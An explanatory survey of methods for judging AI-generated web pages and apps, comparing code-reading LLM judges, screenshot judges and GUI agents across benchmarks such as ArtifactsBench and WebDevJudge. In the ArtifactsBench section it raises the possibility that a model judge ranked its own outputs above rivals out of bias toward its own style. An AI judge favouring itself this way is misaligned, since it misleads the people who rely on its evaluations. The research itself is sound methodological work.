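# Interactive and read-only evaluation of AI-generated artifacts and outputs

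## Reading an output and using it

AI systems now write web pages, apps, games and changes to existing software, and a person or another AI model has to decide whether the result works. The evaluator can read the source code, look at a screenshot of the finished page, or open the page and use it. The verdict on the same page can depend on the method, and researchers ran a series of experiments in 2025 and 2026 to measure how much it differs.

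In this field, an artifact is something an AI system made that a person can render, run or use. (Rendering a page means having a browser turn its code into what a visitor sees.) A behavioural mismatch occurs when an artifact's text suggests one behaviour and its use reveals another. Some outputs, such as medical advice, have no code to run. The closest equivalent to using them is to let people ask the system their own questions and see what they conclude from its answers.

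### Grades of evidence

In read-only evaluation, the judge reads only an output's text or source code and doesn't run it. The judge is often a large language model (an LLM judge) that researchers ask to score an output or to choose between two. In rendered evaluation, the judge sees screenshots or a recording of the running artifact but cannot interact with it. In interactive evaluation, the judge acts on the artifact (clicking, typing, calling its functions) and sees how it responds before giving a verdict.

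Each grade supplies a kind of evidence that the one before it lacks, but a later grade doesn't always include the evidence from earlier ones. A tester who clicks through an app for an hour may never see its code, and could miss a password stored there in plain text. Other work divides the field differently. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey, sorts web benchmarks into static rendering, executable interaction, and a mixed group for preference and agent tasks, and warns that reliance on rendered pictures biases the field toward correctness of appearance. In *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a static evaluation renders the page once and scores a single frame, while other authors also use "static" to describe reading code.

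*FronTalk* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about building websites, explains what the lower grades miss. If choosing an option from a dropdown menu should update the page, a screenshot cannot show the update because it holds only one visual state. Someone reading the code could in theory tell whether the update works, but may overlook small errors that only appear when somebody uses the menu.

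Interactive evaluation takes two main forms, fixed scripts and free exploration. With a fixed script, a program carries out actions chosen in advance. It usually does this through browser automation, which means controlling a real browser from a program, commonly with the Playwright library. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) works this way. Its checker loads the page, matches each action in a reference sequence to an element on the page, and replays the actions in order, taking a screenshot after each successful step. If a step fails, the checker skips the rest, on the grounds that a real user could not have continued either.

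In free exploration, the evaluator decides what to try as it goes. The evaluator can be a person or a GUI agent, a model that operates a graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. The agent chooses each action based on screenshots or the structured page description that browsers provide for screen readers. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) recommends this sort of testing for finding bugs in code that looks correct.

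Many systems fall in between. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent written tests, each with preconditions, a procedure and results to check, but the agent finds the right button itself by repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing what changed. Wu and colleagues built an agent that verifies test cases edited by people to check whether a site follows its instructions. To measure usability, the same agent plays a first-time visitor who explores the site and attempts tasks of its own devising. In that second role it is a simulated user, a model that plays the part of a person using a system, in place of a real participant.

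### The test pipeline

Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, describe all of these methods as versions of one pipeline. The evaluator starts from the request Q and the finished code R, and goes through three steps:

(Q, R) → test cases C → traces T → score S

The first step is to choose test cases, each consisting of something to try and the expected result. The second step is to execute them, which produces traces, or records of the evaluator's actions and what it saw after each one. The third step is to judge the traces.

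A read-only judge skips the middle step and has to rely on the text of the code instead of the trace. Bian and colleagues add that a typical read-only judge has a separate weakness, because it takes its test cases from the code when it should take them from the client's list of requested features. If the AI system left out a feature, test cases taken from the code won't cover it. A judge can also read the request alongside the code, and may well notice the gap if it does.

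Rendered evaluation loads the page and may record whatever moves on its own, but it doesn't choose or perform any actions, so the trace contains no interactions. A fixed script performs actions, but its author chose them in advance, often before the artifact existed. In free exploration, the agent alternates between choosing and performing actions, because what it tries next depends on what it has just seen.

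An exploring agent that works through the screen can observe a component only by its effects there. If no button calls a faulty function, the agent will never find the fault. Bian and colleagues are therefore generous in saying that the agent covers every level at which engineers validate software, from single components through the assembled system to the user's experience.

### One fault at every grade

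Take an invented to-do page. It opens with three items, each with a Delete button, and has a box for adding more. These lines run once, when the page loads:

```
document.querySelectorAll(".delete").forEach(button => {
  button.addEventListener("click", () => button.closest("li").remove());
});
```

The code finds every Delete button and attaches a handler, an instruction for what to do on a click. Whenever the visitor adds an item, another function further down the file builds it with its own Delete button.

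The problem is the word "every". MDN's *Element* reference page explains that `querySelectorAll` returns a static list, so the list includes only the buttons that existed when the method was called. A button added later gets no handler, so clicking it does nothing and produces no error message.

Programmers know this fault well. jQuery's *Understanding Event Delegation*, part of the documentation of a popular JavaScript library, reproduces it with a list of four links and a fifth that is added after the click handlers are attached, so it has none. The fix is to put a single handler on the list itself. A click on an item also travels up to the elements that contain it, so the list's handler catches clicks on both old and new items. Turing School's *js event bubbling and delegation* presents the same fault in an exercise where students read every line of the script before adding a button and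 clicking it to see what happens.

A read-only judge checking whether visitors can delete items finds a delete handler that is correct in itself and answers yes. A careful reader could find the fault in the text, but it is easy to miss because it takes three facts from different places: the lines run once, the list is static, and new items come from another function.

A screenshot doesn't help. It shows three items and three buttons, and one taken after someone added a fourth item would also look correct, because the fourth button appears too.

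A fixed script opens the page, clicks Delete beside the first item and checks that the item is gone. The item is gone, so the script reports a pass, which is correct for what it tested.

Only an evaluator who adds an item and then deletes that same item will see the fault. A script could include this pair of actions if its author thought of it. An evaluator exploring without a script might do it by accident, say by typing "test" into the box and then trying to delete it. Unless someone reads the code closely enough, finding the fault requires interaction, and it also depends heavily on the choice of test cases.

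A common way to check that choice is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or functions that ran during a test. But on the to-do page, a session that adds one new item and deletes one old item reaches 100 percent coverage without revealing the fault.

### What reading and running cannot settle

Even a very good reader cannot always catch such things. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that, for any property that the output of some programs has and the output of others lacks, there is "no effective general method" for deciding from a program whether its output has that property.

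The usual proof is by contradiction, and the to-do page can illustrate it. Suppose a checker could read the code of any page and always tell correctly whether the Delete buttons work. For any program P, we can write a page that first runs P and attaches a working delete handler only after P finishes. The buttons on this page work if P finishes and fail if P runs forever, so the checker could tell whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, a result known as the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist. The result also applies to an LLM judge, because it is a program too.

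However, Rice's theorem only rules out a reader who is right about all programs. Rice himself remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and the to-do fault is an easy case for anyone who has seen the pattern before. Only experiments can show how often a good reader goes wrong on ordinary web pages.

Running a program can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none are left, because any practical test covers only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) illustrates this with a machine at Dijkstra's university that could multiply two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of such integers, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

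The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has a finite set of inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. This is rarely practical for web pages, because the order of the clicks matters as well as the clicks themselves. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion different sequences of ten actions.

Dijkstra took the limits of testing as a reason to read programs. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, he concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text. Such a proof covers every input at once, but he had in mind formal arguments about programs deliberately structured to allow them. An LLM judge that skims a generated web page and gives it 8 out of 10 has not proved that the page is correct.

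### How running tests became the norm

Early research on AI-written code relied on a much cruder kind of reading, mostly scoring a program by its similarity to a reference solution. One such score was BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote 164 Python problems, the HumanEval set, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. (A unit test calls a small piece of code with chosen inputs and checks what comes back.) They then compared the BLEU scores of programs by their 12-billion-parameter Codex model that passed the tests with the scores of those that failed. The two distributions overlapped substantially, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. This can happen because a correct program may look very different from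 the reference solution, and a near-perfect copy can fail because of one wrong character.

In place of likeness they used the pass rate, in a form that allows for several attempts. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass all the tests, the chance that a random draw of k programs includes at least one that passes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 programs of which 20 pass, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 is about 66 percent. The score for a model is the average over all problems.

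Later papers followed the same rule. *VerilogEval* (2023) found the same overlap of BLEU scores for code that describes computer hardware, and it also switched to running tests. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still follows the HumanEval protocol and uses a text-similarity score only as a smooth signal of whether training is stable. These results are not evidence against LLM judges, which do much more than count shared words. The 2021 result shows that one simple kind of reading fails, but it does not test better kinds.

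Unit tests suit a function that takes a number and returns a number, but testing a web page requires opening it in a browser and pressing its buttons, which agents like the one in WebUIProof can do. Tsai and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 149 general web tasks such as dashboards and games. Depending on the model, 30 to 47 percent of the results failed to build or render. Of those that rendered, only 47 to 62 percent passed every test when the agent used them. Claude Sonnet 4 performed best, with about 70 percent of its results rendering and 35 percent of the total passing every test.

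The models are old now, and the rates will have changed. The interesting part is the gap between how often the outputs rendered and how often they worked. However, another model, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, did the testing with at most 15 steps for each task, so some of the failures may be the tester's own.

### False passes and false fails

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a verdict that something works when it doesn't, like the script's pass on the to-do page if someone takes it to mean that deleting works in general. A false fail is a verdict that something is broken when it works, for example because a GUI agent clicked beside the button and reported the page as broken. The counts below are invented and cover 100 features, 60 of which work.

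| | Evaluator's verdict: works | Evaluator's verdict: broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really works | 54 | 6 (false fails) | 60 |
| Really broken | 10 (false passes) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The evaluator is right 84 times out of 100, so its accuracy is 84 percent. Precision and recall give more detail about its errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of items that should have been flagged that the evaluator did flag. Both depend on what the evaluator is flagging. If it flags broken features, its precision is 30 out of 36, or 83 percent, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. If it flags working features, the same table gives a precision of 54 out of 64, or 84 percent, and a recall of 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. A reported "90 percent recall" is therefore of little use unless the paper specifies what was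 being flagged.

Accuracy alone can also make an evaluator look better than it is. One that passes everything without checking would score 60 percent here and find none of the 40 faults.

Borderline verdicts need a rule too. Bian and colleagues let their agent answer "uncertain" and score that answer as a fail. This avoids passing software that may be broken, but it produces a false fail whenever the agent gets lost in a feature that works. Any table like this one also depends on knowing which features really work. That knowledge usually comes from people who test the same artifacts by hand, and they make mistakes too.

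### What interaction costs

Reading code takes one call to a model, but using an artifact takes much more work, starting with deployment. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which describes a system for building web apps from written requirements, contrasts ordinary code, which an agent can run immediately, with a web app, which needs a running server and a browser before anyone can click on anything. The system therefore has to identify the app's framework and start the app. If either step fails, a working app appears broken.

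Generated code also needs a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps a program from harming the machine that runs it. Chen and colleagues built one for HumanEval, even though its programs were only short functions. They wanted to stop untrusted code from altering the host computer, remaining on it permanently, or reading sensitive data and sending it out. Their sandbox ran the code in an isolated container and used firewall rules to block all network traffic except what the experiment needed.

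A fixed test script takes few resources to run once written, but it depends on buttons having particular labels and positions. Two AI-written versions of the same app may differ in both, so a script that works on one can break on the other. GUI agents can handle these differences, but they require model calls and more time, from under two to more than thirteen minutes per app in the tests by Bian and colleagues. According to *From Runnable to Shippable*, they are also often imprecise and prone to errors of their own, which then get mixed up with the app's errors.

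## Showing the judge the rendered result: ArtifactsBench and BigCodeArena

A program can run an app once, take screenshots and give them to the judge along with the code. This is a middle option between having the judge only read the code and sending an agent to click through the app. It takes less computation than using an agent because the judge needs only one model call and doesn't have to operate a browser. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, built the *ArtifactsBench* benchmark of 1,825 tasks around this method. The tasks include games, web apps, simulations, business management systems, and drawings in SVG, a format that describes pictures as text.

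### From answer to score

For each task, the evaluation program takes the last block of HTML or SVG code from a model's answer and uses Playwright to open it in a sandboxed browser window of 1,024 by 768 pixels. It takes three screenshots in sequence, scrolling to capture the entire page. A multimodal judge (a model that accepts images as well as text) then receives the task, the full answer, the screenshots and a checklist, and returns a score.

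Each task has its own checklist of ten items worth ten points each. A language model drafted the checklists and people corrected them. Five items cover what a visitor would notice, such as layout and feedback, and the other five cover code quality, such as whether the code handles bad input or contains redundant parts.

The instructions to the drafting model include a sample checklist for an online chess game. The first item gives 0 points if the core interaction is missing, 5 if the pieces only make basic moves, and 10 if the game follows all the rules, including special moves like castling. The last item is whether the page responds to a click within 100 milliseconds. Both are sensible criteria for a chess game, but they seem hard to judge from three pictures.

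### Agreement with engineers and voters

To check the judge, Zhang and colleagues had several front-end engineers score the outputs of six models on 280 tasks without knowing the judge's scores. The human score was the median of the engineers' ratings. The six outputs for each task form 15 pairs, and agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge and the engineers prefer the same output. A judge choosing at random would agree on about half of the pairs.

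They repeated the test with fewer pictures and with none:

| Judge | Task and answer only | With one screenshot | With several screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.80% | 68.08% | 71.34% |
| o4-mini | 72.41% | 76.25% | 79.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.06% | 87.10% | 90.95% |

All three judges improved when they were shown screenshots. Gemini's disagreement with the engineers fell from about 21 percent of pairs to 9 percent. Most of that gain came from the first screenshot, which suggests seeing the page at all mattered more than seeing it change.

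The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the pictures. Gemini agreed with the engineers more often without pictures than Qwen did with several. The often-quoted figure of about 91 percent therefore applies only to one strong judge. It also depends on which six models were compared, because a pair is easy to rank when one output is far better than the other.

When Gemini had the screenshots without the code in the model's answer, its agreement fell to 74.94 percent, lower than with text alone. Written descriptions of the screenshots helped a little, bringing its agreement to 81.74 percent when it also had the answer. WebDevJudge, covered in the next section, also compares judging from code with judging from images.

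Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking of models with the one from WebDev Arena, a site where people vote between two AI-built web pages. They used a measure called the normalised footrule, which adds up how many places each model moves between the two lists:

consistency = 1 − Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| / D

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the places of model i in the two lists, and D is the largest possible total. ArtifactsBench reached 94.4 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for WebBench, an earlier benchmark. In a list of 12 models, for example, D is 72, so swapping two pairs of neighbours would give 94.4 percent. Two randomly ordered lists would score about a third on average, so 69.4 percent is roughly halfway between chance and a perfect match.

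A judge can rank models well even if its verdicts on single pages are unreliable, because random errors mostly cancel out over 1,825 tasks. A consistent bias would still distort the ranking, and the two main judges disagreed near the top. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, ranked itself above Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-0528, while Qwen ranked it below all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the stronger judge's ability to tell good models apart. A bias toward its own style would produce the same pattern, though Gemini doesn't always favor itself. A later version of the judge scored GPT-5 at 72.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.7.

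### Input that nobody gives

*ArtifactsBench* says in its main text that it takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction, but in its discussion of limitations that it takes them at fixed intervals. Screenshots at fixed intervals can capture an animation that plays by itself, but if nothing is clicked, this is rendered evaluation in the sense used here. A scripted click adds interaction only along the path that the script follows.

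The to-do page from the previous section illustrates both cases. If the program only waits, it takes three identical pictures of three items. The pictures would be the same whether all the buttons work or none do, so the judge has to go back to the code to tell which. If a script only deletes one of the original items, the pictures don't show the fault, which the fixed script also missed.

The chess game needs even more input. White cannot castle until the knight and bishop beside the king have moved, and the bishop needs a pawn to move first. That takes at least three moves by White, with replies by Black in between. A script that doesn't play those moves will never produce a picture of castling, whether the game supports it or not. A judge can look for a castling rule in the code, but the screenshots were supposed to supplement that kind of reading. Still pictures also can't show how long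 the page took to react, so they can't confirm the 100-millisecond response.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separate snapshots may miss problems in long workflows and in the physics of games, and they propose checking state changes by program or analysing video of a whole session. Video would show what happens between snapshots, but it wouldn't show whether a button works if nobody presses it.

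This makes some of the benchmark's results hard to interpret. For example, the early Gemini judge gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 57 on tasks that need only a static picture and 53 on the most interactive ones. Interactive tasks may be only slightly harder for the model, or many of the interactive outputs may have been broken in ways that the screenshots didn't show.

### People who ran the code

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected verdicts from people who could use the programs before judging them. A visitor to the site types a request, and two anonymous models answer it. The site runs both programs in a sandbox and shows the results only when both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can click through each program, edit its code and run it again before voting for one of the two, a tie, or "both bad".

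Over five months in 2025, the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations with 10 models, covering 10 programming languages. The visitors came from over 500 IP addresses, and Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience. They kept 4,731 votes for the analysis, all from conversations in which the visitor made at least two requests and some code ran.

BigCodeArena then tested whether LLM judges could predict these votes. Each of 15 judges saw the visitor's requests and the two final answers, first without and then with the results of running the code, which could be text logs, plots or screenshots. The judge had to choose program A, program B or a tie, with "both bad" counting as a tie, so picking one of the three at random would be right a third of the time.

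Thirteen of the 15 judges did better with the execution results, by between 2 and 9 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 54.6 to 63.8 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the best result, rising from 58.7 to 66.2 percent. The other two judges, both from the InternVL3 family, got worse. The larger one fell from 57.3 to 46.8 percent, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to instability in how some models handle images together with text.

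The gains also varied with the kind of program. Among the 13 judges that improved, the average gain was about 14 points for diagrams, 7 for problem-solving programs, 5 for games and 3 for web pages. According to the paper's text, problem solving gained less than other topics, but its results table shows a smaller gain for web design. One likely reason for the variation is that a picture of a finished diagram contains nearly everything the voter saw, while most of what a web page does may happen after a click. The judges were also somewhat better at web pages than at diagrams before they saw the pictures, so they had less room to improve there.

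Zhuo and colleagues mention in their plans for future work that their judges saw only screenshots of each program as it first opened, while the voters could press the buttons and play the games. This difference in evidence probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The rest could come from weak judges or from voters with different tastes, and the test cannot separate these causes.

The 66 percent here and the 91 percent in ArtifactsBench don't show which method is better. The judges in BigCodeArena had to predict a single visitor's vote, including ties. In ArtifactsBench, the engineers' score was the median of several ratings, which removes some of the noise. Newer models may read pictures better than the 2025 models both experiments used as judges, but they still can't see a state of the program that no picture contains.

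Even so, Zhuo and colleagues replaced the voters with such a judge in an automatic ranking, AutoCodeArena. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had matched 62.2 percent of the human votes, compares each model's programs with those of GPT-4.1 on 600 prompts. That rate of agreement may be enough to rank models that differ widely, for the reason given above about random errors, but it is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting any one program.

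### Whether looks predict function

If good-looking apps were also the ones that worked, a judge could infer function from pictures and be right most of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation across models between the scores for visible qualities and those for code. But the same judge gave both scores after looking at the same pictures, so an attractive page could have raised its opinion of the code. Better evidence would need to measure appearance and function separately.

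*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) measured how generated websites look. Ten commercial tools that turn a description into a website or app each built sites from the same 30 written briefs, for a total of 300 sites. Then 194 designers, developers and other professionals made 4,075 comparisons between pairs of sites, without knowing which tool had made which. They had to view each page in full before answering one question, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?", and they could not choose a tie.

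A tool called Orchids won 67.5 percent of its comparisons, while Replit came last with 38.9 percent. The ratings used to rank the tools had wide margins of error, and only the bottom two tools, v0 and Replit, had 95 percent intervals entirely below that of Orchids.

Jung and colleagues limited the benchmark to visual craft, so the ranking gives little information about function. They also gave each tool a second attempt and up to two repairs per attempt if a page failed to display, so the experts never saw the worst failures. They say that the best tools produced more working controls and fewer broken states, but they give no score for function.

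Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, had people use the apps as well as look at them. They gave 96 prompts to each of three platforms (Firebase Studio, Bolt and Replit) and tried to put all 288 resulting apps online. Each rater opened one app and attempted a task, such as adding a medicine to be taken at 9:00 in the morning, then rated how clear and easy the app was. The rater did the same with a second app made from the same prompt, then saw the two side by side and chose between them on looks, ease of use and trust. The study had 205 raters after the researchers removed careless participants.

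| | Firebase Studio | Bolt | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal: comparisons won | 45.5% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| Ease of use: comparisons won | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| Ease of use: rating alone, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.81 | 3.85 |
| App loaded, by automatic check | 84.4% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| App appeared, by raters' reports | 68.2% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The ease-of-use ranking reverses between the second and third rows. Firebase won most often on ease when raters saw two apps together, but it had the lowest score when they rated each app separately, right after trying the task. Perhaps the better-looking app seemed easier to use when the two were side by side. Ortiz and colleagues prefer the explanation that people are poor at rating an app in isolation and much better at comparing two. The separate ratings are indeed close together, and only the difference between Firebase and Bolt was statistically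 significant. The two rows also cover different sets of apps, because an app could be rated separately even if its rival failed to load.

The study's evidence for a persistent gap between visual polish and functional reliability is weaker than its abstract suggests. Nobody systematically tested whether the features worked. The automatic check only tested whether the app's address responded and whether a browser could find something visible on the page. The conclusion even says that platforms need not trade one quality for another, because Firebase ranked first on every side-by-side measure.

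The loading figures give the claim some support. Firebase won easily on looks, yet its apps loaded for raters no more often than Replit's. The results for looks, ease and trust also leave out the most obvious failures, because they come only from comparisons in which both apps loaded. These were 1,071 of the 1,986 comparisons that remained after the checks on raters. In the other 46 percent, at least one app failed to load.

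The automatic check and the raters disagreed even on whether an app had loaded, giving different answers for 34 of the 288 apps. If the raters were right, the check wrongly passed apps about as often as it wrongly failed them. Firebase accounted for 18 of the disagreements. Ortiz and colleagues suggest the cause may be slow loading or rendering problems that a person would notice but the check would miss.

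Both studies included Bolt and Replit, and both the professionals in UI-Bench and the general public in the other study thought Bolt's output looked better. But the two platforms were about equal in the separate ratings for ease, and Replit did slightly better on loading. Two or three platforms are far too few to establish how looks and function relate. That requires measuring both for each app, which WebCraftBench, covered in a later section, does for aesthetics and usability.

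Another approach is to change how an app looks and check whether its function changes too. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares runs of coding agents with and without a prompt that asks for good design. The prompt raised the ratings for colour, typography, layout and polish together. The functional scores stayed within the normal variation between runs and, if anything, were slightly lower. So a developer can make an AI system's apps look better without making them work better, and a judge that relies on appearance would still reward the change.

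In one run, the agent (Claude Opus 4.7) added a blur effect to give the page visual depth. The agent concluded that the effect had blurred a comment panel and broken dragging. A screenshot taken with the panel open could have shown the blurred text, but only trying to drag something would have revealed the other bug.

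## Reading against clicking on the same web pages: WebDevJudge

The judges in ArtifactsBench and BigCodeArena saw pictures of running programs but could not use the programs themselves. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared models that read web pages with a GUI agent that clicked through the same pages, and checked both against experts. The agent was worse than the best reading models at choosing the better of two pages. On the simpler question of whether a visitor can carry out a given task on a page, the reading models and the agent were equally accurate but made mostly opposite errors.

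### The pages and their labels

The pages come from the voting site WebDev Arena. Li and colleagues started with 10,501 requests, each with two pages and a visitor's vote. After removing duplicates, they had a model rate each request from 0 to 10 for how much interaction it called for. They kept requests that scored at least 8 and were also safe and reasonably clear. A chess game would qualify, for example, but a site selling chocolate bars would not. They then dropped pairs in which a page failed to load or came up blank, sampled 700 of the remaining 1,713 pairs, and discarded another 46 while labelling them, which left 654 pairs.

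Choosing requests that need a lot of interaction should favour an evaluator that clicks. Removing pages that don't open should favour one that only reads, because a reader may miss that fault, while anyone who tries to open the page notices it at once.

The visitors' votes were a poor standard. Two experts used and compared the pages in 100 of the pairs. They agreed with the original votes on 53 percent of the pairs and with each other on 65 percent. Most of the disagreement was over ties. With ties left out, the experts agreed with the votes on 77 percent of pairs and with each other on 91 percent.

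To get more consistent labels, Li and colleagues wrote a rubric tree for each request. A rubric tree breaks a request into requirements, and breaks those into checks with a yes-or-no answer. It has three branches, which for a book review page might include the following checks:

- Intention: the page is for reviewing books.
- Static: there is a field for the book's rating.
- Dynamic: a visitor can type text into the review box.

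The average tree has about 30 checks, of which 16 are static, 11 are dynamic and the rest concern intention.

In a trial on 50 pairs, annotators who used hand-written trees agreed on 92 percent of them. Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, so Li and colleagues also tried trees written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement was 90 percent, and the researchers used model-written trees for the remaining pairs. The final labels include 545 pairs with a winner and 109 ties. The annotators agreed on 89.7 percent of a sample.

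The trees may not account for all of this improvement. The annotators also had written guidelines, which told them to put working functions ahead of looks and to name a winner whenever they saw an important difference. The second instruction alone would have prevented many disagreements over ties. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, so their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but not that ordinary visitors would share it.

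### Choosing the better page

Li and colleagues tested 17 models as readers. Each model received the request and the code, and most models that accept images also got a screenshot of the page as it first opened. The model rated each page from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria. The page with the higher total won, unless the totals differed by one point or less, which counted as a tie.

UI-TARS-1.5, a GUI agent from ByteDance, did the clicking, using the rubric tree as its test plan. For the static branch, it navigated the page looking for the listed elements. It attempted each dynamic check as a task, with at most 5 steps for a simple action and 15 for a complex one. The pipeline then calculated the share of checks each page passed, and the page with the higher weighted score won.

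GPT-4.1 was the best read-only evaluator, agreeing with the expert labels on 70.3 percent of pairs. The agent agreed on 60.6 percent and humans on 84.6 percent, while always choosing the second page would score 42 percent. The ten-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the agent may not be due to clicking, because GPT-4.1 saw both pages together, while the agent graded each page without seeing the other. They also used different criteria.

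| Judge | Pages seen | Criteria | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Both together | 1–5 ratings | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | One at a time | 1–5 ratings | 60.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | One at a time | Rubric tree | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One at a time | Rubric tree | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI agent | One at a time | Rubric tree | 60.6% | 70.8% |
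| Humans | Both together | Not stated | 84.6% | Not stated |

The fair comparison is between the three judges that graded one page at a time with the rubric tree, and there the readers still lead by about 4 to 6 points. One reader, DeepSeek-V3, had only the code because it doesn't accept images. Seeing both pages together accounts for much of the rest of the readers' lead. It added over 8 points on average across the readers, probably because a judge that compares two pages doesn't need a fixed idea of what a good page is.

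Li and colleagues attribute the agent's result to errors that build up along its pipeline. Some checks are too vague or too specific, and then the agent gets lost on the page or misreads what it finds. But the readers in the fair comparison worked from the same kind of checks, so bad checks alone can't explain why the agent did worse. Most of the difference probably comes from the agent's trouble using the pages.

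The scoring also gave limited weight to the dynamic checks, on which the agent did best. They make up only a third of the weighted score, while static checks make up half. When Li and colleagues scored the pages using one type of check at a time, the agent agreed with the experts on 55.7 percent of pairs with the dynamic checks, 51.1 percent with the static checks and 39.5 percent with the intention checks. The last figure may be so low because each page has only three or four intention checks, so two pages often get the same score.

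Part of the gap between GPT-4.1 and humans comes from ties, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they measured the human figure. GPT-4.1 matched 460 of the 654 labels. It was right on 455 of the 545 pairs with a winner, so it recognised only 5 of the 109 ties. Ties therefore account for 104 of its 194 errors. The scoring rule makes missed ties likely, because totals can range from 13 to 65 and two pages will seldom score within one point of each other. A looser rule for ties might have narrowed the gap without any change to the judge.

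GPT-4.1's verdict changed on about 15 percent of pairs when Li and colleagues swapped the order of the pages. Counting those pairs as ties, an obvious remedy, lowered its agreement with the experts from 70.3 to 68.3 percent. The experts saw a clear winner in most of the pairs on which the judges' verdicts changed.

### What a screenshot adds to the code

Five of the readers also judged the pairs from the code alone and from the opening screenshot alone:

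| Judge, seeing both pages together | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2% | 60.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2% | 62.4% | 63.6% |

These figures are lower than those in the main comparison, where GPT-4.1 reached 70.3 percent with both the code and the screenshot, so they are comparable only with each other. The code clearly helped the judges more than the screenshot did. Adding the screenshot to the code improved results by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but it made all five judges slightly worse when they graded one page at a time.

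In ArtifactsBench, by contrast, the first screenshot raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with engineers by 8 points. Differences between the two sets of pages may explain the contrast. For WebDevJudge, Li and colleagues had already used screenshots to remove blank pages, the fault that a screenshot shows best. They had also selected requests for interactive pages and told annotators to put function first. A screenshot of the opening screen shows little about how such a page behaves.

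People face the same limit when they judge from screenshots. In *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators compared apps this way, and their preferences were used to check an automated judge that tests the running app. Their comments showed that disagreements were mostly about interaction, such as whether a filter narrows a list correctly.

### One task at a time

Choosing the better of two pages involves many judgements, including some about taste, so Li and colleagues built a second test, WebDevJudge-Unit, with a simpler question. For each of 105 requests they generated a web page, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to five tasks for it, each with an expected result. For example, one task is to click the "Market" tab, which should bring up a list of cryptocurrencies. A person then tried each task on the live page and recorded whether it was feasible, meaning that they could do it and get the expected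 result. Of the 502 tasks, 279 were feasible.

Two models judged the tasks by reading the code, and UI-TARS-1.5 judged them by attempting them. Precision and recall here refer to tasks flagged as feasible. Li and colleagues report only percentages, but the numbers of errors follow from them. GPT-4.1's recall of 90.0 percent means that it correctly passed 251 of the 279 feasible tasks and wrongly failed 28. Its precision of 72.1 percent means that those 251 were 72.1 percent of everything it passed. It must have passed about 348 tasks, 97 of them wrongly. The same calculation for the others gives this table:

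| | GPT-4.1, reading | DeepSeek-V3, reading | UI-TARS-1.5, clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72.1% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 93.5% | 70.3% |
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| False passes, out of 223 | 97 | 114 | 42 |
| False fails, out of 279 | 28 | 18 | 83 |

GPT-4.1 and the agent each misjudged 125 tasks, but 97 of GPT-4.1's errors were false passes and 83 of the agent's were false fails. GPT-4.1 identified only 56 percent of the infeasible tasks, compared with 81 percent for the agent.

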